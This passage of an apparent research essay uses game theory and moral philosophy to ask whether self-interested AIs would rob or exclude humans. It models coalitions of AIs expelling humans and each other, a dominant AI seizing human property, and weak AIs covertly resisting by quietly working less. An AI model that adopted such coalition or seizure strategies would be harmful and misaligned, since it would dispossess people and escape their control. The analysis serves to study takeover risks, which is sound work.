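A version published in 2025 used five models as both writers and judges, and added summaries of films. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed almost 22,000 choices from that version to test whether each model chose its own writing more often than the other models chose it. The difference was about 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to 4.6 points. The design would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, showed no special preference for each other's text.

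An experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) points the other way. When Żatuchin applied the same test to it, models favoured their own text by about 15 points and text from their own model family by almost as much. But the models were answering questions, and a passage that a model had written tended to agree with what it already believed, which may be why it preferred the passage.

All this is very weak evidence that AIs share an identity. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether the models recognised another model as the author. A person who has a chatbot write her advertisement would benefit from the same preference, so the preference is for a style of prose and favours many humans too. The models also gave up nothing by their choices and had no reason to fear one another. A model's liking for another model's sentences is little evidence that it would defend that model from robbery,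 and the models tested are now several generations old.

### Blurring the line

Assadi disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what AIs would do, but on either view humans are in more danger if a clear line separates them from every AI. Assadi thinks AIs are more likely to rob humans if a powerful, sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. He is more hopeful if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside people in organisations.

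Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) turns this into advice for living with any strange and possibly powerful creatures, whether robots or aliens. People should play down the difference between "them" and "us", rely on similar institutions, and live intermingled with the creatures so that many natural alliances include members of both groups. Those institutions should treat the two groups with as few formal differences as possible. Hanson thinks people worry too much about how far robots' values will differ from their own, since trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

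A wide range of robots, uploads and hybrids would help blur the line between humans and AIs, and so would ordinary trade and friendship between them. An organiser who could not say exactly whom the AIs were about to rob would find it harder to gather allies, and more AIs would wonder whether the definition covered them. Separate courts or property registers would make the line clearer, even if lawmakers created them to protect humans.

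Blurring the line between humans and AIs would still leave an attacker other ways to divide the group. If "human" became too vague, strong AIs might propose to exclude everyone who no longer worked. Humans would be no safer under that rule, but obsolete AIs would also lose protection and so have an immediate reason to resist. How much their resistance helped humans would depend on how many of them there were and what they could do.

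In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson emphasizes contracts for retirement and inheritance most. Older generations could use them to save for later life and to pay younger generations to keep certain loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would fail too. An AI saving for its own obsolescence under the same kind of contract as a human pensioner would have a direct interest in seeing the pensioner paid. That interest would be weaker if the contracts recorded which of them was human.

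## Two existing boundaries: humans who cannot bargain, and animals

A pensioner and an ageing AI can both sign a contract while they still have something to offer. Newborns and people with severe mental disabilities can't, yet human law protects their lives and property. Moral philosophers disagree about whether self-interest could justify protecting them, and their arguments closely resemble those in the dispute about AIs.

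On one view, justice is a set of rules that people keep because everyone is better off with them. David Hume imagined creatures that live among humans and can reason, but are far too weak to resist them. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) recounts his conclusion that humans should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. David Gauthier, who defended a modern theory of this kind in 1986, accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside it. Critics answer with the vulnerability objection, which holds that a theory can't be a theory of justice if it leaves out the weakest people. In the case of the twelve AIs, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures.

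### Carruthers's slippery slope

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers tries to bring all humans under the protection of morality while leaving animals out. He starts from contractualism, the view that moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose without knowing their own abilities or their place in society, but they know they are rational, so they seem to have no reason to protect anyone who isn't. Carruthers accepts this result for animals, which he assumes are not rational agents, but the same reasoning also seems to leave out babies and very senile people.

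One possible answer is that rational agents would protect senile people because they may become senile themselves. This resembles Assadi's argument that AIs would protect idle humans because the AIs expect to be idle one day. Carruthers rejects the senility argument for two reasons. Many people say they would rather die quickly than live with senility, and someone who has lost all their memories, beliefs and desires may no longer be the same person. Neither reason applies well to an obsolete AI, which could keep its memories and goals and would presumably still want its savings.

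Carruthers's own argument has five steps:

1. Babies become adults gradually, old people become senile gradually, and no sharp boundary separates an adult of low intelligence from one with a severe mental disability.
2. A rule that protected only rational agents would therefore leave room for argument about who was covered.
3. Unscrupulous people could use this to withdraw protection from others, such as people of low intelligence or those they regarded as sexually deviant.
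4. Rational agents who want to be safe therefore have reason to give every human the same basic rights.
5. The boundary between humans and animals is sharp, so they can exclude animals without running this risk.

To support the last step, Carruthers imagines someone arguing that because animals have no rights, babies have none either, and so nobody can object to exterminating Jews. He thinks even people who wanted to exterminate Jews would not take this argument seriously.

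Carruthers also thinks that a rule excluding some humans would be unstable because parents could not live with it. Suppose your parked car blocks the entrance to a mine, and a man trapped inside must wait five days to get out unless he destroys it. You would probably let him destroy the car, but no parent would let him destroy their child for the same reason. So protecting children only as things their parents value isn't enough. This argument depends on love, so it would help humans only if AIs were strongly attached to them.

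### Could the line go somewhere else?

The slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction about how people behave. Carruthers admits that a rule giving people more rights as they became more rational would be coherent, and that people who understood it could answer anyone who tried to abuse it. But he argues that most people do not think very theoretically and need a rule that is easy to understand.

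Many societies have practised infanticide without going on to kill adults. Carruthers answers that custom and religion kept those societies stable, whereas modern rules have to survive open discussion. Most of those societies were also close to starvation, and he thinks that killing one person so that others can live need not deny that person's rights. He also says that letting a baby die may be ungenerous without violating any right. He concedes a good deal by appealing to custom, because this implies that a line drawn within humanity can hold if people have grown up with it.

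A line within humanity could also be sharp. A law that protected people only from their first birthday would leave very little doubt about who was covered. Carruthers can reply that such a law would get people used to the idea that some humans have no rights, but then the danger comes from excluding any humans at all, not from the lack of a clear line. He also defends a rule that permits early abortion, although no sharp boundary separates a foetus from a baby. He thinks people naturally feel less for a foetus and so would not extend the rule to babies. On this account, a blurred boundary can hold because people feel differently about those on either side of it.

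Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), argues that babies and animals should either both have rights or both lack them. Carruthers thinks rational agents would want people to sympathise with animals for the animals' own sake, since someone who is cruel to animals may also be cruel to people. But he gives babies rights because it is useful for everyone to believe that babies have them. Boonin-Vail sees no reason why a useful belief should create rights for babies and not for animals. He still agrees with Carruthers that it is implausible that denying rights to animals would lead people to deny rights to one another, which is the point that matters most for AIs.

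The link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people suggests another way robbing humans could alarm weak AIs. They might take it as a sign that the robbers were callous, whatever rule the robbers claimed to follow. They would learn little from it if everyone already knew that the robbers cared only about themselves.

### Protecting people who can never repay

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to answer the vulnerability objection without a slippery-slope argument. He argues that rules for mutual benefit need not reserve the benefits for those who contribute, and supports this with a game in which self-interested players share with people who can't contribute.

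*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. In each round, players are paired at random, and one of each pair is randomly chosen as the provider, who produces something valuable and decides how much to offer the other. An active partner can reject the offer, which destroys the goods, but an inactive partner can do nothing. Providers offer half to innocent partners, and a player who gives an innocent partner less than half, even an inactive one, becomes guilty. Other providers then offer the guilty player nothing, and active partners reject whatever the guilty player offers.

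Sugden gives a simpler version, in which workers collect money for whichever of them is sick. A worker who fails to pay when required loses good standing, and gets nothing if he falls sick before making another required payment. Some workers can never pay, but always count as in good standing.

Suppose there are ten workers, two of whom can never pay, and one worker chosen at random falls sick each month. Suppose also that each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. A worker who can pay receives seven contributions when sick, worth 21 in total, or an average of 2.1 a month. The table compares three rules from that worker's point of view.

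| Rule | Average aid received | Average cost | Net gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for any sick worker | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Pay only for sick workers who can pay in return | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Under the second rule, a worker who refuses to help a colleague who can never pay saves 1, but he has a one in ten chance of being sick next month and losing aid worth 21, an average loss of 2.1. He therefore does better to help if the scheme has at least an even chance of lasting another month. So self-interest can sustain a rule that protects people with nothing to offer.

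The third rule is also an equilibrium, and it leaves the able workers better off. If nobody loses standing for ignoring the two who can't contribute, no able worker gains by helping them. Eriksson points out that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, so the model needs a reason why self-interested people would choose to punish someone for ignoring these two. They might share with everyone if they couldn't tell who would never contribute, but she thinks it is usually easy to identify people with permanent and severe disabilities.

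Sugden agrees that self-interest would not start the inclusive rule, because nobody would agree to exchange aid with someone who could never give any. But once able workers had their own scheme, they might find it inhumane to leave out colleagues who were unable to pay through no fault of their own. They might also stretch the rule, almost without noticing, from "everyone who is well should pay" to "everyone who is well should pay if they can". Self-interest would then be enough to sustain the wider rule.

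*Strategic Justice* therefore answers only part of the objection. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Chad Van Schoelandt, 2022) distinguishes three claims: that such a system can't protect the vulnerable, that it might not, and that it probably won't. A game with one protective equilibrium refutes only the first.

AIs would have an advantage over Sugden's workers. The law they inherited would already cover humans, so they would only need a reason to keep the inclusive rule, not to create it. In the example, however, all eight able workers would gain 0.2 a month by agreeing to drop the other two, and none would face greater risk, because they could go on insuring one another against becoming unable to pay. AIs could similarly protect any AI that had once done useful work and exclude humans born too late to do any. Assadi's argument works only if the AIs doubt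 that the exclusions would stop with those humans.

Vanderschraaf worries that his theory may be too inclusive because, without a requirement to contribute, a society could owe the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. The same punishments that protect a helpless colleague could protect a pig if people refused to deal with anyone who harmed one, but most human societies have not settled on that rule.

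### Ants, pigs and people

Humans kill animals in great numbers and take their land, and human rights have not visibly unravelled as a result. Filan put this case to Assadi on AXRP. He said people who worry about AI would compare the gap between AIs and humans to the gap between humans and tigers, which people readily cage, rather than the one between clever and less clever people.

Assadi answered that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could follow instructions and understand wages, people could hire them to clean the insides of pipes. He took this example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. People might even give mosquitoes fake blood in exchange for not being bitten. Humans already understand trade, and Assadi thinks they would keep the forms of property they could understand, even if AIs also had forms that humans couldn't.

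This explains why nobody employs ants but not why people kill pigs. Babies can't understand an offer either, yet people don't treat babies the way they treat pigs. Filan made a similar point, that animals seem to understand well enough that they don't want to be killed.

Assadi's next answer on AXRP was that animals don't follow the rule themselves. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he was sure that chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. He thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals did not kill one another. Filan replied that this was the wrong kind of reciprocity. In Assadi's argument, AIs spare humans because they fear stronger AIs, so people should likewise spare pigs because they fear AIs, however the pigs behave.

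Filan's reply seems right. Babies don't keep rules either, and human restraint would be worth very little to AIs that humans could not harm. Eriksson argues more generally that people gain nothing by promising to spare someone who could never hurt them. Reciprocity would help humans mainly while they could still do damage. Assadi was not at all optimistic about what AIs would do if humans were committing terrorism against them.

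Assadi also argued on AXRP that most people have never considered that something stronger might one day judge them by how they treated animals, whereas AIs will know from the start that later AIs are coming. This is his best reply, because the difference bears directly on why AIs would hold back. But people who work on the risks of AI have considered this possibility, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat, although more of them are vegetarian than in the general population. Assadi said that he might reconsider his own diet. What these people eat is only slight evidence, since one person's diet will hardly change how AIs treat humanity, whereas a vote by twelve AIs could change a great deal.

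Filan then asked whether AIs might discover a way of coordinating as far beyond humans as language is beyond ants. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major advance of this kind. Assadi replied that there might be several more advances, and that AIs that missed one would then have reason to fear exclusion along with humans. Humans might also be able to upgrade themselves enough to take part. Filan accepted that there was unlikely to be exactly one such advance left. But once AIs had made the last advance, the most capable AIs would no longer have to fear being excluded by a later one, and humans would have to rely on the threat of a strike by the weaker AIs.

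Animals are also an imperfect test because pigs, like the hen in the barn, never had a person's legal rights to lose. And no human expects to become a pig, while an AI may well expect to become obsolete. The example is therefore better evidence that a norm protecting only one kind of being can last for a long time than that a group can safely withdraw protection from those who already have it.

### The same argument with AIs inside the line

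Carruthers argues that babies should be protected because they fall on the human side of a clear line and any line drawn among humans would be open to abuse. AIs could reason the same way and settle on "protect all AIs", because a rule based on ability would have no obvious cut-off. An old, idle AI would then be in the position of a baby in Carruthers's argument, and humans would be in the position of animals.

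Carruthers would disagree with this conclusion. He thinks only prejudice could prevent people from giving all rational agents the same basic rights, and humans would still be rational agents however capable AIs became. But this argument gives a reason only to AIs that want rules everyone could freely accept. AIs that want only to be safe would have just the slippery-slope argument, which gives them a reason to protect weak AIs but not humans.

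The weak AIs might not be safe either. Carruthers's argument depends on most people being bad at handling fine distinctions. If AIs could apply a graded rule accurately and keep it from gradually excluding more AIs, the strongest could exclude weak AIs without endangering themselves, so they wouldn't need a clear line around all AIs. If AIs couldn't do this, the strongest could protect themselves by drawing the line between AIs and humans. His argument doesn't give the strongest AIs a reason to spare humans in either case.

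## Game models of when exclusion continues and when it stops

Carruthers's argument depends on how well people, or AIs, can handle fine distinctions. Economists have also studied exclusion with models that omit such distinctions and include only how much force each party has. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) imagine a society whose members all have some guns. A group with more guns can eliminate a group with fewer, and the winners can then turn on each other to divide the resources among fewer people. The paper was published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

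### Self-enforcing coalitions

Each party in the model has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. The coalition that ends up ruling divides a fixed pie among its members in proportion to their power. A party that loses its place can never return. Promises about the future aren't binding, so the members of a coalition can't commit to making the next expulsion the last.

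A coalition wins within a larger one if it has more than half of the larger one's power. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that would both win within it and be self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because one can settle the smallest groups first:

1. Mark every single party as self-enforcing, since it has nobody left to expel.
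2. Check each pair. If one member has more than half of the pair's power, it can expel the other, so a pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal.
3. Check each group of three, then each group of four, and so on, using the results for smaller groups.
4. If the whole society is self-enforcing, everyone stays. If not, list the self-enforcing coalitions that have more than half of all power. The one with the least total power rules.

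The last step follows from how coalitions divide the payoff. Any two coalitions that each have more than half of all power must share a member, and that member gets a larger share of the payoff in the coalition with less total power. As long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power, the procedure gives a single answer. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same answer from a game in which coalitions expel outsiders in stages.

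Suppose that three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third. If the AIs with 3 and 4 did so, their shares of the pie would rise from 25 to 43 percent and from 33 to 57 percent. But the AI with 4 would then have a majority and could take everything, so the AI with 3 refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason. The AI with 5 can't act alone against a combined power of 7, so all three stay.

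If a fourth AI with a power of 10 enters the game, it can defeat any two of the others but not all three, who have 12 between them. None of them will join it against the rest, because it would dominate any coalition of two or three that included it. The other three already form a self-enforcing coalition and have more than half of all power, so they expel the strongest AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that a strong party might therefore give up some of its power to become acceptable to others. If the fourth AI cut its power from 10 to 4.5, it could join the AIs with 3 and 4, and these three would expel the AI with 5. The fourth AI would then get 39 percent of the pie instead of nothing. This works only if the others are sure that it can't regain the power it gave up, which may be hard to show for an AI that can copy itself.

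Sometimes the weakest party is excluded rather than the strongest. If four parties have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the party with 2 is excluded. The other three can hold each other in check without it, because 4 and 7 together exceed 10.

### Adding humans to the model

The table adds humans, as a single party, to several groups of AIs.

| Power of each AI | Power of humans | Who stays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
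| 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 | The three AIs | The AIs already hold each other in check |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1.5 | Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 | They have 8.5 of 13.5, and none of them outweighs the other two |
| 5, 4 | 2 | Everyone | The stronger AI has less power than the other two parties together |
| 5, 4 | 0.5 | Only the AI with 5 | It has more power than the other two parties together |
| 5, 4, 0.7 | 0.6 | Everyone | Without either weak party, the AI with 5 would have a majority |

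In the first case, the three AIs expel humans and then stop. They are as safe from each other as they were before, and each gains slightly because it no longer has to share with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this outcome, but in the model it doesn't depend on humans being a different kind of agent. The three AIs would expel another AI with a power of 0.1 just as readily.

In the third case, the AI with 4 has a selfish reason to protect humans. If it helped expel them, it would be left alone with a stronger AI that could expel it. The other two have 6 between them, so the stronger AI can't expel anyone without help, and exclusion never starts.

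When humans have a power of only 0.5, the AI with 4 loses everything along with them, even though it did not choose to exclude them and gained nothing from their exclusion. It would have been safe if humans had had a little more than 1, the difference in power between the two AIs. Safety depends on this gap, not on how weak humans are compared with either AI. If the AIs had powers of 5 and 4.95, a human power of 0.1 would be enough to keep all three safe.

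The last case comes closest to Assadi's argument that weak AIs should worry about what happens to humans. An AI with 0.7 needs humans to keep their 0.6, because the strongest AI would otherwise outweigh everyone else. If humans lost their place, the weak AI would lose its own immediately.

In this model, exclusion continues when removing one party upsets the balance of power among the rest. Removing a party with almost no power often leaves that balance unchanged. If humans could do nothing in a fight, as in the case of the twelve AIs, the AIs would usually have no reason in this model to keep them. If humans' money could buy machines or allies, it would count as power, and humans would matter more. Their best allies might then be the second-strongest AIs, which would have the most to fear from the strongest.

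### Twelve AIs and new arrivals

Parties of roughly equal power form a self-enforcing coalition under majority rule only if their number is 1, 3, 7, 15 or another number of the form 2ᵏ − 1. Groups of four, five or six would shrink to three. A group of seven holds together because any majority that broke away would have four, five or six members, and some of them would expect to be excluded next.

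Twelve AIs of nearly equal power would therefore not be safe from each other. Seven of them could expel the other five, raising their shares from about 8 percent each to about 14 percent, and could then stop. The seven weakest would form this coalition, because it has the least total power. The twelve AIs in the running example have very unequal abilities, so their result would depend on the exact figures. But the equal case shows that AIs might expel each other even if they had never touched human property.

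A stable group may also not stay stable for long. Acemoglu and colleagues find that adding or removing a single member always upsets a self-enforcing coalition under majority rule. Suppose developers release a new AI with power 1.5 into the society of AIs with powers 3, 4 and 5. The new AI then takes the place that humans took in the second row of the table, and the AI with power 5 loses its place. Small changes in the power of existing members don't have this effect. But if new models keep arriving, the AIs might have to settle again who is safe after each release, whether or not they had kept humans under the law.

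### Safer AIs may have less need of weak allies

In the cases so far, a bare majority of power is enough to expel anyone. An attack might need a larger advantage if AIs could defend their computers well. Suppose attackers need more than 60 percent of total power. This higher threshold can make the weakest less safe, even though it seems to protect everyone.

| Power of each party | Who stays if attackers need more than 50% | Who stays if they need more than 60% |
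|---|---|---|
| AIs with 3, 4 and 5 | All three AIs | The AIs with 4 and 5 |
| AIs with 5 and 4, humans with 2 | Everyone | The two AIs |
| AIs with 5 and 4, humans with 0.5 | The AI with 5 | The two AIs |

The AIs with 4 and 5 can now trust each other, because the stronger has 56 percent of their combined power, which is no longer enough to expel the weaker. Together they have well over 60 percent of all power, so they can safely expel everyone else. The AI with 3 had been safe under the old rule only because these two could not trust each other. Acemoglu and colleagues make the general point that a higher threshold need not lead to larger ruling coalitions, because it makes some smaller ones stable.

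Binding promises would have a similar effect. In the first example, the AIs with 3 and 4 would both like to expel the AI with 5 and share the pie. They don't, only because the AI with 4 can't make a binding promise not to expel the AI with 3 next. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is natural to assume that nobody in politics can make such promises. AIs might be able to make them if they could build a trustworthy treaty bot, and the ruling coalition could then be much smaller. So tools that let AIs trust each other could remove one of their reasons to keep weaker parties around.

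### What the AIs would learn from an exclusion

The coalition model contains no learning from precedent. Everyone knows how much power everyone else has and can work out in advance who will be expelled, so when the AIs with power 3, 4 and 5 expel humans, none of them learns anything about the other two. A weak AI's risk of losing everything later, called *p* in the earlier calculations, is either 0 or 1 here and depends entirely on the balance of power. The model therefore can't test the main claim in Assadi's argument, that an exclusion would change what AIs expect of each other.

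The total to be divided is also fixed. Nobody works or invests less after an exclusion, so the strongest AIs lose none of the output that Assadi expects fear to destroy. And since shares depend on power, the model can't represent a party like the humans in the running example, who own a great deal but can't defend it. In the model, a coalition will expel someone for even a tiny gain if it can do so safely.

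Real AIs would have to guess how strong their neighbours were and how far ahead they could think. An AI with 3 that believed its partner's promises might join a plot against the AI with 5 and then lose everything. Other weak AIs that saw this would learn not to join the next plot. An exclusion could make later ones less likely if onlookers remember that the junior partner was the next victim. But if humans are the only victims and every AI that took part is still safe years later, onlookers might learn that joining benefits them.

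### Stable because the alternatives are not

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) extend this reasoning from coalitions to constitutions and other arrangements that a society can change. They find that an arrangement can last even when enough members to overturn it would prefer a different one. Those members keep the current arrangement because they expect their preferred one to be unstable and to lead to something they like less.

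The following example applies this idea to AIs, using invented numbers. Each weak AI gets a payoff of 2 a year under a law that protects everyone, 3 a year under a law that protects all AIs but no humans, and nothing under a law that protects only strong AIs. Strong AIs do better under each law than under the one before it. They need the weak AIs' support to exclude humans, but once they have taken most of the humans' property, they can exclude the weak AIs without help. The weak AIs would like the second law to last, but they expect the strong AIs to replace it with the third, so they vote to keep the first.

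The weak AIs' patience makes a difference. Suppose that each year counts for 95 percent as much to them as the year before. If the second law lasts *n* years before the strong AIs replace it, a weak AI should prefer it to the first law when

3(1 − 0.95ⁿ) > 2.

This is true when *n* is 22 or more. A weak AI that expected to be safe for 22 years would therefore vote to exclude humans, even if it were certain that it would be next.

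Where a society starts also matters. AIs that inherit a law protecting everyone may keep it for these reasons. If the same AIs started with a law that protected only AIs, the weak ones could not save themselves by voting, and the strong ones would move straight to the third law. This somewhat supports the hope that AIs that start under human law would keep it, as long as the weak ones can block the first change.

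The same fear can block changes that would benefit everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that societies often resist more efficient arrangements because of what might follow. For example, weak AIs might oppose a faster court system run by the strongest AIs, even if its first judgments would be fair.

### A ruler and two groups

In the coalition model, the parties can expel anyone, including the strongest. In Weingast's 1997 model, a ruler already holds power, and the question is when the groups under him can keep him from robbing them. The payoffs below come from Cason and Mui's version in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012).

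The ruler can rob either of two groups, East and West, or both, or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A robbery fails only if both groups resist, and resisting costs a group something whether or not it succeeds. A robbery takes 6 from its victim but gives the ruler only 3, and the rest is wasted. If the ruler robs only one group, he pays the other 1 for its support. The table shows how each party's payoff changes compared with no robbery, if resisting costs 1.

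| The ruler's choice | Response | Ruler | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob both | Neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Rob both | Both resist | No gain | −1 | −1 |
| Rob East and pay West | Neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Rob East and pay West | Only East resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Rob East and pay West | Both resist | No gain | −1 | −1 |

When the ruler robs both groups, they face a stag hunt, in which each should resist if it expects the other to and give in if it doesn't. When he robs only East, West does better by not resisting, whatever East does. East knows this and gives in as well. The ruler can therefore rob East safely even if the two groups would have resisted together had he robbed both.

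If the ruler, East and West play only once and care only about their own payoffs, the game has three equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. The ruler robs both groups in one, only East in another, and only West in the third. The three parties would get the most in total if the ruler robbed neither group, but that is not an equilibrium.

The case of the twelve AIs looks much like this if the strongest AIs are the ruler, humans are East and the weaker AIs are West. The weaker AIs get a share of what the strongest take from humans and have no immediate reason to object. But East can help West resist, while humans might be unable to help the weaker AIs. If so, the weaker AIs would have to stop the robbery alone, and humans could not help them in return later.

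### When the game goes on

Weingast argued that groups can do better if they face the ruler repeatedly. West might defend East today because East would otherwise refuse to defend West tomorrow. Suppose that the ruler gives up for good after one defeat, but that if West gives in, East never helps it again. Suppose also that the ruler then picks his victim by tossing a coin in each later round. If West gives in, it gains 1 now but loses an average of 2.5 in every later round, since it is as likely to lose 6 as to gain 1. If it resists, it loses 1 now and nothing afterwards. Resisting is better as long as each round has at least a 45 percent chance of being followed by another.

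This result depends on the coin choosing the victim. If the ruler robs East every time, West collects 1 in every round and never has a reason to resist. A boundary between AIs and humans could have the same effect, because weak AIs would expect the next robbery to fall on someone other than themselves. Assadi's argument requires the choice of victim to be closer to random.

Yet the victim in this game has something new to lose in each round, like a farmer with a yearly harvest. If the strongest AIs took everything from humans at once, they could no longer pay weak AIs from that source and would have to stop paying them or find another victim. A ruler who lives on regular payments from humans may therefore be less dangerous to weak AIs than one who has just taken everything from humans and still wants more.

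Weingast concludes that limits on a government's power last only if officials have an interest in respecting them. A constitution or a pact between rival groups can help by serving as a focal point for resistance. If East and West have agreed on which acts they will both resist, neither has to guess whether the other will think a particular robbery serious enough to resist. He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, among other cases. Dragu and Polborn draw a similar lesson from their model of officials, and suggest that campaigns to publicize human rights laws can make governments more likely to obey them.

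But an agreed limit can only help groups choose between equilibria that already exist. It works when the ruler robs both groups, or when each group fears enough for its own future. It would not lead West to resist if, whatever East did, West gained by keeping quiet. Nothing in the model favours a limit that protects humans over one that protects only AIs.

### What people did in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game with volunteers. Playing repeatedly made rulers less likely to rob one group and pay off the other, but they still did so at least half the time. Whether players knew when the game would end made little difference.

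The rulers could also respond to what had happened in earlier rounds. If West defended East in one round, the ruler often robbed West in the next. This threat can deter even people who dislike the robbery enough to pay to stop it, because they can't be sure the other group would defend them in return. When Cason and Mui shuffled the groups' labels in every round, so that a ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, the groups he had paid were significantly more likely to resist. Weak AIs might likewise be more willing to oppose the robbery of humans if they could do so anonymously, perhaps by quietly working less.

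Robbery fell substantially when the groups could send each other private, non-binding messages stating only whether they meant to resist. The message from the group that stood to gain mattered most, and stated intentions helped groups coordinate resistance more than the record of who had resisted before. This is some evidence against the claim that AIs would judge each other mainly by past conduct, although a message about the next round is much easier to believe than a promise about the next thirty years.

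*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) replaced each player with a group that had to decide together. Rulers attempted divide and conquer, and the others resisted, as often as when individuals played. Communication again helped. The results may therefore also apply to organisations, and perhaps to AIs that act as large teams of copies.

They may be too optimistic about AIs in another way. Cason and Mui explain much of the resistance by assuming that some people will give up money to stop a ruler from robbing someone else. In their account of the single-round game, a player who cares only about its own payoff always takes the ruler's offer. The AIs in Assadi's argument all care only about their own payoffs, so they would resist only if they feared for themselves.

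## A single dominant AI and its successors

A dominant AI has no neighbours that could learn from how it treats humans, so Assadi concedes that his argument fails in that case.

Chakrabarti (2025) updates an open letter to future AIs that James Miller, Olle Häggström and two others wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti suggests that even an AI without rivals may create agents that later become able to harm it. Sparing humans would be a step towards a norm against eliminating one's creators, and those agents might then follow that norm and spare the AI.

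This gives a selfish AI a reason to spare humans only if four things are true:

1. A successor with other goals may come to hold power over the AI.
2. The AI cares what happens to it, or to its property, after that.
3. The successor would treat the AI's conduct towards humans as a precedent for its own decision.
4. The successor has a reason of its own to follow that precedent.

A successor can't expect favours from an AI it has already overpowered. If the successor is also selfish, its only reason to treat that AI well is worry about how its own successor will treat it. Economists have studied chains of players like this to explain why young workers would pay pensions to old people who will never repay them.

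### The pension game

In a game between overlapping generations, new players keep arriving as old ones leave. Peter Hammond analysed a simple version in 1975, in which each player decides once how to treat the player before it and then depends on the player after it. Offerman, Potters and Verbon tested this version on students in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (1998). The table keeps the experiment's payoffs but presents the choice as sparing or robbing a predecessor.

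| The AI's choice | Its successor spares it | Its successor robs it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare its predecessor | 50 | 15 |
| Rob its predecessor | 70 | 30 |

If the successor will do the same thing whatever the AI does, the AI gains 15 or 20 more by robbing its predecessor than by sparing it, depending on what that is. But if the successor will spare only an AI that spared its own predecessor, the AI gets 50 by sparing and 30 by robbing. If the successor would never spare a robber, the AI does better by sparing its predecessor as long as it sees more than a 43 percent chance that the successor will spare it in return.

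In Hammond's game, the old have no power, but the young may support them because the next generation can judge the young by how they treated the old. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws let mice make all the big decisions and give them most of the property. They predict that humans would end up with almost all the power. The mice are as helpless as Hammond's old, but the humans don't expect anyone stronger to judge them by how they treated the mice.

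The simplest rule for such a chain is to spare your predecessor if it spared its own. If everyone follows this rule, no AI gains by being the first to rob. But if one AI does rob its predecessor, the next AI is supposed to rob the robber, and its own successor would then rob it, leaving it with 30. It could get 50 by sparing the robber, because its successor looks only at its latest act. The threat meant to deter the first robbery is therefore not credible. This means the equilibrium is not what game theorists call subgame perfect, which requires that the players would still want to follow their strategies after any sequence of earlier moves.

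Either of two changes to the rule solves the problem. The first is a *grim trigger*, under which each AI spares its predecessor only if every earlier AI did the same. After one robbery, every AI robs the one before it, because an AI that expects to lose everything anyway has no reason to spare its predecessor. The second is a milder rule that doesn't count robbing a robber as an offence. An AI that punishes a robber then gets 70, its successor spares it, and the robberies stop.

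### A chain with humans and a chain without them

In Hammond's game, the first player makes no choice and depends on the second. If humans are the first player, the dominant AI is the second, and a rule of sparing whoever held power before you protects humans.

Suppose instead that the AIs spare only other AIs, and judge each other only by how they treated AIs. No AI came before the dominant one, so it can rob humans without its successor holding that against it. Its successor spares it, and every later AI is in the same position as in the previous case.

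| Rule for the chain | Humans | Dominant AI | Each later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare whoever held power before you | Keep their property | 50 | 50 |
| Spare any AI that held power before you | Lose their property | 70 | 50 |

Both rules can sustain themselves, as long as each AI knows the full history. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves more generally that players who live long enough and overlap for long enough can sustain almost any outcome that benefits all of them. Jacques Crémer's 1986 model of organisations with finitely lived managers is similar. The theory therefore allows both a chain that protects humans and one that leaves them out.

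Hammond thought players would see that cooperation was in their interest and settle on it. That may explain why the AIs would choose a chain of sparing over a chain of robbery, but it doesn't explain why they would include humans. The later AIs, who would have to enforce a rule that includes humans, do equally well under a rule that excludes them, and the dominant AI prefers to leave humans out.

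Later AIs could have a self-interested reason to count the robbery of humans as an offence. Under the milder rule, the dominant AI's successor gets 50 if it has to spare the dominant AI, and 70 if everyone agrees that the dominant AI is a robber. By robbing humans, the dominant AI would therefore give its successor an excuse not to spare it. Under a grim trigger, the successor would get only 30 if everyone agreed that the dominant AI was a robber, so it would rather say that humans never counted. But a successor that wants an excuse may find one whatever the dominant AI does. If the dominant AI expects to lose everything in any case, it has no reason to spare anyone.

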